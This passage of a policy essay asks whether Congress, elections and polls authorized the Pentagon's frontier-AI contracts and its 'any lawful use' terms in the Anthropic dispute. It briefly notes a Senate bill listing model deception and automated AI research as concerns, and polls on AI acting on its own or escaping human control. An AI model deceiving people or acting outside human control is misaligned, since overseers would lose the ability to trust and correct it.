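The decision to buy frontier AI falls comfortably into the first category. Congress passed a statute for prototypes, encouraged the Pentagon to use it and supplied the money. Hegseth's rule that contracts must allow "any lawful use" is closer to the second. He can argue that the power to make an agreement includes the power to set its terms, which would move the rule into the first category, but no statute required him to insist on this term. The order to contractors to boycott Anthropic went beyond what Congress had allowed,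 at least in Judge Lin's view. Congressional backing can therefore vary widely within the same policy, and critics have a stronger case against the terms than against the purchases.

Jackson was classifying presidential powers, so for his purposes it was enough that Congress had spoken. Our citizen is asking whether voters had given Congress a mandate to pass on. A statute also stays in force until Congress changes it, even if circumstances change in ways that could end an ordinary agent's authority. Congress's regular amendments to section 4022 are good evidence that it still agrees to a power it created in 2015, but weaker evidence that the public does, since the public has had little reason to follow them.

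Citizens may also be morally responsible for an award that was not properly authorized by law. Suppose the Pentagon official who had to sign the written determination for an award forgot to do so. The award would be legally defective, but it would be strange to say that the missing signature released 340 million people from responsibility for it.

### What Congress has said about AI

Congress has passed laws specifically about the Pentagon's use of AI, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets military policy. The House passed the 2026 act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

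The act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up adoption, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain. Several others deal with risk:

- A committee of senior officials must write a policy on advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.
- A second team must develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models by June 2027, and use it on major systems by January 2028.
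- The department must write security standards for AI contractors, weighing the cost of "slowing down" development against the benefit of reducing risks to national security.
- Officials must tell the defense committees within 30 days if they waive the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

Separate rules require intelligence agencies to track how well the AI they buy performs, including its safety and lawfulness. But Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance.

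This is far stronger evidence that Congress authorized the decision to buy AI than the Supreme Court found in the camps' funding in *Endo*. Congress wouldn't tell the Pentagon how to assess the models it buys unless it expected the Pentagon to buy some. The provision on security standards is also the nearest thing to a congressional view on our citizen's concern. Congress treated slower development as a drawback that officials have to weigh honestly against the danger. In a memo about three weeks later, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress may have to be persistent to make sure officials actually weigh the two.

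The provisions are also rather weak. The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. It was due to be created by April 1, but at the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that it existed. The assessment rule covers only systems with at least 500 users in the department, so it could miss a very powerful model that a small team uses for something dangerous. On June 5, Trump gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to review their buying procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline passed long before Congress's assessment framework was due.

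### The unfinished rules

In February 2026, during the dispute over terms, four senators wrote to Anthropic and the Pentagon, urging them to keep talking. They were the leading Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and on defense appropriations. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls the letter "genuinely thoughtful" but complains that it arrived as the talks were about to end, and that the Senate can do more than send a note. The letter could not bind anyone, but the senators help write the Pentagon's policy and budget, so they were better placed than almost anyone to turn their concern into law.

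Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed its agreement in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Members then introduced several bills, the most successful of which came from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons on June 8. Two days later, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft 2027 NDAA that largely followed their bill, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would require that people can supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a record of failures and near misses. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those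 in rival Democratic bills.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the department update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and extend it to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also has sections on reporting AI incidents and deploying new models quickly, so the House, like the Senate, wants the military to use more AI with more checks on it.

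A few proposals come closer to our citizen's worries. An amendment to the House bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, addresses risks from the "procurement" of advanced AI as well as from its use. S. 4656, a Senate bill (text on govinfo), lists kinds of model behavior that should concern the Pentagon, including deception and automated research toward more powerful AI.

None of this was law by the fall. The House passed its NDAA on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to Michigan Public's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (2026). The Senate then lacked the votes to begin debating its version, Legis1 reports. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A late NDAA isn't unusual.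 The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calculates that since fiscal 1977 these acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and the 2026 act did not become law until mid-December.

The FRONTIER Act is the main bill on the AI companies themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on July 23 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. Because these duties fall on developers, the act would make the government's purchases safer without deciding whether the government should make them. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a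 Democratic representative was still pushing for a September committee session on the bill. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

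### Should Congress decide?

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Congress should have settled the terms from the start. He accepts that a company may refuse to sell its product for some purposes and that the military may buy from someone else, but he wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then say which missions it could fly. Like Tillipman, he objects to making the rules by private negotiation, and he points out that they then depend on who happens to be defense secretary or chief executive.

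Rozenshtein asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different administration in 2029 that wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support civil rights enforcement. Most of them would want the government to be free to drop it. A principle that lets suppliers set limits will sometimes protect limits these readers hate. Rozenshtein also argues that, since the government can switch suppliers, only limits set by statute would outlast both the contract and the president.

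Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), though the bargaining bothers him less. He sees the dispute as basically a procurement disagreement that turned ugly when officials threatened to use emergency powers. He doesn't mind suppliers building in safeguards, as aerospace contractors do all the time. But he thinks that everyone will treat a safeguard as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it, and that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in statute and military doctrine.

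The usual reply is that a modern government can't hold a vote on every contract. The Pentagon buys too much, members of Congress know too little about most of it, and if they picked suppliers, they would soon favor companies with factories in their own districts. For these reasons, Congress passes general laws and lets officials choose. That delegation is itself a democratic decision, because elected members made it in public and can reverse it, and voters who dislike it can elect other members.

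The reply is right about contracts. It would be a good answer to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that, Axios reports, wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. But it mostly doesn't apply to Rozenshtein and Castro, who want Congress to write general rules about how AI is used and let officials buy within them. Their approach also delegates decisions to officials, but Congress would settle more of the important questions first.

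Reversing a delegation is also harder than the reply suggests. To take a power back, Congress normally has to pass a law, which the president can veto. It can instead decline to renew the funding, but with lump sums and stopgaps, a member may have to vote against funding the whole department to object to one AI program. A milder version of this problem arose with the 2027 NDAA, when senators from both parties agreed on limits for autonomous weapons, but the limits stalled along with the rest of the trillion-dollar bill.

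A better argument for delegation is that the technology changes so fast that detailed statutes soon become obsolete. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that stricter rules could expire after a year or two, so that Congress would have to reconsider them. This would suit authorization theories well, because Congress would have to renew its agreement while members could still remember what they had agreed to. But Congress could miss the deadline for renewal, as it has missed others.

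Congress can make decisions about particular AI products. The 2026 NDAA banned the Pentagon from using certain foreign ones, and it named the Chinese company DeepSeek. This makes it harder for critics to say that Congress overlooked the American models, which were in the news at the time, and harder for officials to say that Congress couldn't have decided how the Pentagon may use them.

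## Elections and public attention

Congress and the president can pass on only the authority that voters give them. An election could authorize AI contracts in two ways. Voters could approve the contracts beforehand by choosing a candidate at least partly because of a promise that covers them. Or voters could later remove officials whose decisions they reject, which would give officials a reason to stay within what voters will tolerate. This second way works only if voters notice what officials did.

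### The Republican promise of 2024

The most likely source of such a promise is the platform that Republicans adopted in July 2024. In it, they pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had campaigned on repealing the order since shortly after Biden signed it in October 2023 (Fortune, 2024), and he repealed it on the day he took office (Fortune, 2025).

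This was a good campaign promise because the party made it in public, months before the election, and specifically enough for anyone to check whether Trump had kept it. It also shows that AI was put to the voters in 2024.

Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, but that promise did not cover buying AI. The order dealt with threats to civil rights, privacy and national security, as TIME explained. A government could repeal it without buying a chatbot. The promise was most relevant to the contracts where it affected the government's own use of AI. The Biden administration had told agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public, or stop using them. In January 2025 Trump told officials to review everything that followed from Biden's order and suspend whatever didn't fit his new aims. A careful reader of the platform might have guessed that agencies would soon face fewer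 restrictions, but could not have guessed that the Pentagon would hire four AI companies or later insist on "any lawful use".

She would also have had to find the promise. Grant's *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* locates it in the fifth subsection of the third chapter, on the economy. TIME described it as "buried among" positions on abortion, immigration and crime. Fortune judged that people were talking about AI a lot but it wasn't yet a top concern for voters.

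### What a winning vote reveals

An electoral mandate is the claim that an election result approved a particular policy. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that American presidents almost never have one. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, breaks the usual claim into four parts:

1. The election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals whom the largest group of voters wanted as president.
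3. It reveals that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies.
4. So the president's policies should prevail when Congress disagrees.

The first two parts are safe. The third could easily be false, and the fourth depends on it.

Dahl relies on survey evidence from another political scientist, Stanley Kelley, who studied the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Some of the winners' major policies had the support of large majorities of the people who cared about them. But no more than 21% of respondents named any one of these policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties, so people can agree with a candidate's policy without voting for him because of it. Trump won just under half of the popular vote in 2024, which was not a landslide, and it is very unlikely that more voters would have named AI as their reason than named the biggest issues of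 1964.

A ballot also bundles many issues into one choice. Suppose five people vote on the basis of three issues, and each picks the candidate she agrees with on most of them:

| Voter | Agrees with the winner on prices | On immigration | On AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Winner |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Winner |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Winner |
| 4 | No | No | No | Loser |
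| 5 | No | No | No | Loser |

The winner gets three votes out of five, but only two of the five voters agree with the winner on any given issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox: a majority elects a candidate even though a majority opposes each of the candidate's policies. Real elections are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that a candidate can win with almost any pattern of support for their policies.

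One reply is that voters accept a candidate's whole platform, even if they only care about part of it. This is fairly plausible for policies that were in the platform, so perhaps Trump's voters did authorize the repeal of Biden's order, even those who had no view about it. The reply doesn't work for the Pentagon contracts, which weren't in the platform, and it doesn't show that people who voted for other candidates authorized either policy.

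Kelley's account of mandates also includes a rule that, except in emergencies, governments shouldn't make major policy changes until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. This rule gives our citizen a more promising argument than anything about the platform. Neither party asked voters in 2024 whether the armed forces should depend on frontier AI, or who should decide what the models may do. Officials could answer that a trial with $2 million committed isn't a major change, or that competition with China is an emergency. Each answer is reasonable, but the two are hard to defend together, because an emergency would normally call for more than a small trial.

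Dahl concluded that winning an election does give a president the right and the opportunity to try to have policies adopted by constitutional means, and that members of Congress get the same. That resembles the broad mandate that defenders of the contracts need. It supports the purchases well, because officials made them under statutes that Congress had passed, but it gives little support to Hegseth's order to boycott Anthropic, because Judge Lin found that no statute allowed it.

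Hegseth's claim that the president and the American people would decide how the military uses AI also has a long history. Dahl traces the idea that a president speaks for the whole people to Andrew Jackson, who used it to defend firing his Treasury secretary during a fight over the national bank. Jackson had a better case than Hegseth, because the bank became the main issue of the 1832 campaign, while AI was far from the main issue in 2024. Jackson had vetoed the bank's charter before the 1832 election and won, and even his opponents admitted in private that voters had more or less ratified his policy.

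### Punishing a decision afterwards

Voters who never approved a policy can still punish the people responsible for it. This demands less of voters in one respect, because they don't have to predict in 2024 what the Pentagon will buy in 2025. But they must still learn about the decision, work out who made it, care enough to let it affect their vote, and have a candidate who would have decided differently. The threat of punishment influences officials beforehand only if they expect all this to happen.

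AI contracts do poorly on most of these counts. The officials who signed them don't run for office. Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. Members of Congress can truthfully say they never voted on the deals. Voters also can't hold anyone accountable for deals they haven't heard of.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers (those the target's managers oppose) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures mostly stay out of it and managers usually get the rules they want. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) states Culpepper's main finding that business loses power over an issue as the public comes to care about it. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, gives the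 example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest. Hardly anyone cared about these until the Enron scandal, after which the industry's quiet influence stopped working.

This evidence comes from four countries and one area of law, so we can't use it to determine how much attention is enough. Still, a procurement clause is a lot like a takeover rule, since both are technical and few outsiders read them. The comparison fails in one respect, because managers in Culpepper's study mostly wanted the same thing, whereas the AI companies disagreed with each other and were dealing with a customer that could ruin them. OpenAI's amendments after the public backlash fit Culpepper's finding, although the Pentagon kept "any lawful use".

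Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that quiet politics is still "alive and well" although politics as a whole has become much noisier. That seems right for AI too, since a subject can get heavy news coverage while people settle the details in private.

### How often policy follows the majority

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, give our citizen a reason to be careful before concluding that a policy most people oppose can't be authorized in a working democracy. They used national surveys to estimate support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education, and then compared those estimates with what the states did.

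They found that states respond to opinion but often don't match it. A state is more likely to have a policy if more of its people want it, but policy agreed with the majority only about half the time, no more often than a coin toss would. These findings are compatible. If states adopted a policy only once 65% of people supported it, opinion would matter, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would go against its majority. On issues that got more attention, states responded more to opinion and were more likely to do what the majority wanted.

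In a more recent study with similar results, Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. This is more often than expected by chance, but they still voted against the majority about one time in three.

If a mismatch with public opinion were enough to defeat authorization, about half of the state policies in Lax and Phillips's study would be unauthorized, including some that nobody thinks of as undemocratic. A critic could accept that and conclude that American democracy works badly. Otherwise, she needs another reason to single out AI contracts, and the effect of salience suggests one. Legislators who defy the majority on a prominent issue risk losing votes over it, while officials who make an obscure purchase take almost no such risk.

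### Do voters mind presidents acting alone?

Trump and Hegseth set much of the policy on AI contracts without asking Congress for a new law. If voters dislike and punish this way of making policy, presidents have a reason to seek wider approval. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether voters react this way, describing the same policy to everyone but randomly varying how the president achieves it.

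Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, showed about 1,700 American adults descriptions of three imaginary presidential candidates. One supported medical marijuana, one supported lower corporate taxes and one wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others read that they would "act without Congress". Promising to act alone reduced support for the candidates and made respondents much less likely to believe that the candidates respected the rule of law. The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the policy, which is encouraging because a president's supporters are best placed to restrain the president.

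Christenson and Kriner got quite different results using real presidents. In *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump* (2016), they described Barack Obama's plan to cap student loan payments. Democrats liked the plan more than Republicans did, but it made almost no difference to either group whether Obama acted alone or through Congress. In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), they concluded from five experiments that people mostly judge unilateral actions by party and policy, and that the public check on presidents is "far from automatic".

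Later experiments have mostly supported them. *Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski 2021) found no penalty for acting alone during the coronavirus pandemic. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski 2022) did find one, even when the alternative was no change. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* (Goehring and Lowande) reports the broadest test, which was run shortly before the 2020 election and covered 15 policies and two presidents.

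| Experiment | People surveyed | Who acts | Effect of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves and Rogowski | About 1,700 | Imaginary candidates with no party | Support 12 points lower (marijuana), 9 (taxes) and 3 (troops; not statistically significant) than with a bill |
| Christenson and Kriner | National sample | Obama, on student loans | 71% support, against 73% with a bill; not significant |
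| Lowande and Rogowski | More than 8,000 | Government in the pandemic | No penalty |
| Goehring and Lowande | 4,350 | Obama or Trump, on 15 policies | No penalty in approval |

The imaginary candidates probably explain much of the disagreement. If people know nothing about Candidate Jones except a policy and a plan to ignore Congress, the plan will weigh heavily. If the president is Obama or Trump, most people have already made up their minds. Reeves and Rogowski have a good defense of their method, though. Real presidents avoid acting alone when they expect the public to punish them for it, so a study of what presidents did will miss those cases. Goehring and Lowande partly avoid this problem because some of their scenarios never happened. They still found no penalty, even though their respondents thought a president who signed an order had less respect for the rule of law.

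The first experiment's most relevant result for AI contracts is the weak one on troops, because people may expect presidents to make military decisions. But this is only one example, and sending troops abroad is a much more familiar decision than hiring OpenAI.

Christenson and Kriner (2017) showed that objections from Congress reduce public support for a president's action, especially when members argue that the president is taking over Congress's job. Voters seem to rely on Congress to alert them. But none of the Pentagon's four frontier AI awards was large enough to require advance notice to the defense committees, so the members best placed to alert voters had no guarantee of hearing about the deals in time.

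Goehring and Lowande also went back to their respondents about a week later and told them whether the president's policy had worked. Failure cut approval of how the president had handled the issue by about 6 percentage points, among the president's own party as well as the opposition. News of success brought no reward, apparently because people had treated the announcement as a success already. Outside an experiment, they may never get the second message. *The New York Times* mentioned only about 15 of presidents' unilateral actions a year between 2001 and 2018. If executive orders get so little coverage, a contract signed several levels below the president will usually get less. **Voters can't punish what nobody tells them about, whatever they think of presidents who act alone.**

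### Attention to AI and attention to contracts

Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. This question can miss people who worry a good deal about AI but worry more about prices or immigration. It also doesn't isolate concern about government contracts, since people who answer "AI" may be thinking about their jobs or their children's homework, and nobody names contracting mechanisms such as other transaction agreements.

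The actions of people and politicians are a better guide to the contracts. In the 2024 campaign, voters encountered AI mainly as a source of fakes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* mentions a robocall imitating Biden and images of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. When the Pentagon awarded the contracts in summer 2025, there was no boycott and no letter from senators. Both came only in early 2026, during the Anthropic dispute.

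The public did pay attention, but mostly to the dispute itself. Someone could follow it without learning what OpenAI's amended clause allowed. Google signed its own Pentagon agreement in April without a comparable backlash, which suggests that the public had reacted to the dispute rather than to the government buying frontier AI.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They were on course for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House, their largest majority there in nearly two decades, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties talking about AI, particularly lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots.

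The result probably wasn't a verdict on Trump's AI policy. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, AI probably didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups that favor AI safety did well. That is some evidence of which way opinion leaned where AI did come up. But it is weak evidence that the successful groups' messages helped, because a group can back winners whatever its message in a year when one party wins nearly everywhere.

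Dahl's argument applies to Democrats as much as to Trump. Voters in 2026, like those in 2024, had many other reasons for their choices, so the 2026 election didn't reject the contracts any more than the 2024 election approved them. Dahl noted that in 1984 Ronald Reagan won by a landslide while Democratic candidates for the House won 52% of the vote. From January 2027 the president and Congress will again both be able to claim that the people sent them, but neither has a special right to say what the people meant by their votes.

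"Low-salience" therefore no longer describes AI policy well, since candidates don't campaign on subjects they think voters have never heard of. The term probably still fits the contracts. The three subjects WilmerHale picks out concern people's jobs, bills and children, and someone could have strong views on all of them without knowing that the Pentagon buys frontier models.

That could change soon. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in the coming year and warns AI companies to be careful about voluntary commitments, which should match what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice may be relevant to a company with an unpublished safety arrangement with the White House. Morrison Foerster expects many committees to investigate AI and data centers. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House's main oversight committee, wrote only "Lawyer up" in his election-night statement.

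But investigators may have other priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its categories include surveillance, data centers, and ties between the White House and industry. Military AI contracts don't have their own category, although an inquiry into surveillance or industry ties could easily cover them. The latest entry on November 24 concerned the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hearings would give the public a better chance to judge the contracts than it has had so far, but the new members don't take office until January 3.

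### Silence in 2025 and silence in 2026

If citizens didn't approve the contracts through elections, they may have done so by not objecting. Simmons lists five conditions for silence to count as consent. These can be applied to a citizen who said nothing when the Pentagon announced its awards in July 2025, and to another who said nothing about them in November 2026, when she voted based on grocery prices.

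A citizen who saw the Pentagon's announcement could not have known that her consent was called for, because it wasn't. The Pentagon was reporting what it had already done. A voter knew that she was being asked for something, but it was her choice of representatives. She may well have heard about the Anthropic dispute, but that would not have told her that her silence would settle it.

*Did each citizen have a definite and reasonable period in which to object?* The first citizen had no such period, because the White House's request for comments on its AI plan hadn't covered the awards. The second had a campaign lasting several months, which is plenty of time to raise an issue, but no one had set that time aside for objections to this one.

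*Was it clear when the period ended?* The period never began in 2025, so it had no clear end. Election Day was a clear deadline for voting for Congress, but officials could still sign new deals the next morning.

*Could she object by reasonable and fairly easy means?* Either of them could have written to a senator in ten minutes. In Simmons's boardroom, the chairman has asked for objections and will presumably act on them, but no official had promised to count letters about OpenAI. Voting is easy for most people, but it works as an objection only if some candidate on the ballot publicly opposes the contracts.

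Both easily pass the test of whether a citizen could object without a serious penalty. The government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, but ordinary voters who complained faced no similar threat.

The first citizen fails at least three of the conditions. The second does better on timing but still fails the condition of knowing that the situation called for her consent. Since Simmons requires all five, neither has tacitly consented to the contracts. More publicity alone wouldn't have changed that. Someone would also have had to ask citizens for their consent, for instance by publishing a proposed rule for frontier AI purchases and telling people plainly that officials would treat silence as agreement.

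Hardly anything a modern government does would pass this test, though, so failing it doesn't make AI contracts special.

The extra attention matters more to Beerbohm, who thinks ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't easily have known better. A citizen who had never thought about government AI in July 2025 had a fairly good excuse. After a year of lawsuits, boycotts and campaign speeches, her ignorance is harder to excuse, even though she hasn't consented to anything since.

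## What polls for slower AI development show

Few Americans have told officials what they think of the Pentagon's AI contracts, but thousands have answered polls about AI, and most of them want it to develop more slowly or more carefully. A critic can argue that officials must have known this, and so can't claim to have acted for the public when they hurried to buy frontier AI. The argument's strength depends on what the pollsters asked and how firmly people hold the views they gave.

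### Too fast, too careless or too little regulated

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) both report whether people think AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The polling firm YouGov has asked a similar question several times for *The Economist*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question that sounds similar but only asks whether AI is moving faster than people expected.

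Other pollsters made people choose between speed and care. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes one such poll. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes another, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran for Fox News. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people think the government has done enough to regulate AI.

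| Poll | When and whom | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios with Harris | May 2025, Americans | Companies create AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later, or quickly, even with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Balara, for Fox News | December 12–15, 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
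| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026, 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right, 16% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% right |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026, 1,397 adults | AI is moving faster than expected, not as fast, or about as expected | 51% faster, 8% not as fast, 38% as expected |
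| YouGov, for *The Economist* | May 9–11, 2026, Americans | Similar to Pew's | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 adults | Similar to Pew's | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% right |

News organizations, universities and a research center sponsored these polls, so the results don't come from groups that campaign for a slowdown.

Polls consistently find that most respondents think AI development is moving too fast. YouGov put the share at 71% in early May, 65% three weeks later and 63% in late July, which almost exactly matches Pew and AP-NORC. Majorities of both parties hold this view. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

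People don't seem to say "too fast" just to give the pollster an answer. Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three main answers, yet the share who said "too fast" was only a point higher than in Pew's poll.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. Their predictions about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their answers from about four months earlier, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions about where AI is taking the country were about as stable as their reports of their own use. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance.

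### What "too fast" leaves open

None of these questions mentions the government buying AI, and a person can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worries most about losing his job. He imagines driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night, whereas an office chatbot for Pentagon staff won't replace him.

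Many people share some version of our citizen's worry about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But in a YouGov poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The 64% who say AI is developing too fast therefore don't all fear the same thing, and a given contract may bear on only some of those fears.

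Wanting more AI regulation doesn't necessarily mean opposing government purchases of AI either. Someone who wants stricter rules for new drugs doesn't usually want army hospitals to stop buying medicine. The Annenberg item closest to the civilian contracts was about the effectiveness of government services, and opinion was divided. In the spring, 31% expected AI to make services worse, 24% expected it to improve them, and most of the rest expected equal good and harm or weren't sure.

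### With China in the question

If people stopped favoring caution as soon as a pollster mentioned China, Trump could say that the public wants a slowdown only until it hears his main argument against one.

The Fox News poll did mention China, and about 80% still preferred care. But "careful development" is easy to favor. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports a harder question. In March, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% weren't sure. Among those who chose a side, 57% gave the cautious answer, far below Fox's 80%.

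More respondents still saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say so (48% against 42%). Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also leaned toward caution. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. But they rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

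**Most people still support caution when a poll mentions China, but the majority can shrink from large to narrow.** An official who read only the Napolitan result could fairly conclude that the country was split.

### Safeguards, a ban or nothing

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the most deliberate attempt to find out how much wording matters. The institute polls on AI policy, and it ran and published this survey itself, using 1,007 likely voters from online panels on June 10 and 11. It made people choose between three policies, two at a time:

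- Required safeguards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Required safeguards beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
- A ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The ban in these questions would last until research showed that more powerful systems were safe. The answers are consistent, since respondents overall preferred safeguards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But a reader who saw only the third result might conclude that most Americans want to stop AI development, and would conclude the opposite from the second result alone.

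The institute also asked about government oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. One of these questions included the argument that government should help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, and 69% still preferred a focus on safety review. A separate question on shared international safety standards included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions, and 55% supported the standards while 26% opposed them.

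The most lopsided result is partly due to its wording. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument. But its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, shows that the 78% question described safeguards as a way to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, and gave no advantage of having no regulation. Another item stated that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI, then asked whether people agreed that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Disagreeing with that would seem reckless to many people, so the 84% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

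The survey's questions on data centers are the best guide to how people would answer a poll on AI contracts. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% preferred a ban. When the data center came with safeguards, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and more people chose the data center. A poll on government AI purchases would probably find a lot of opposition if the purchase were unrestricted and much less if it had strict limits. Anthropic's contracts had such limits, which Hegseth's policy rules out.

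### AI in the military

Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 51% to 36%, but split almost evenly on its use of AI for surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favor and 44% against. Republicans supported AI targeting by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%, so the parties' agreement on the speed of AI development doesn't extend to its use in targeting.

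Other pollsters asked about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults that the firm ran for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation on February 25, two days before the Pentagon's deadline. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist*, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,541 registered voters.

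| Poll | Let the company set limits, or side with Anthropic | Give the military full use, or side with Hegseth | Democrats for the company | Republicans for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | 44% | 25% | 64% | 24% |
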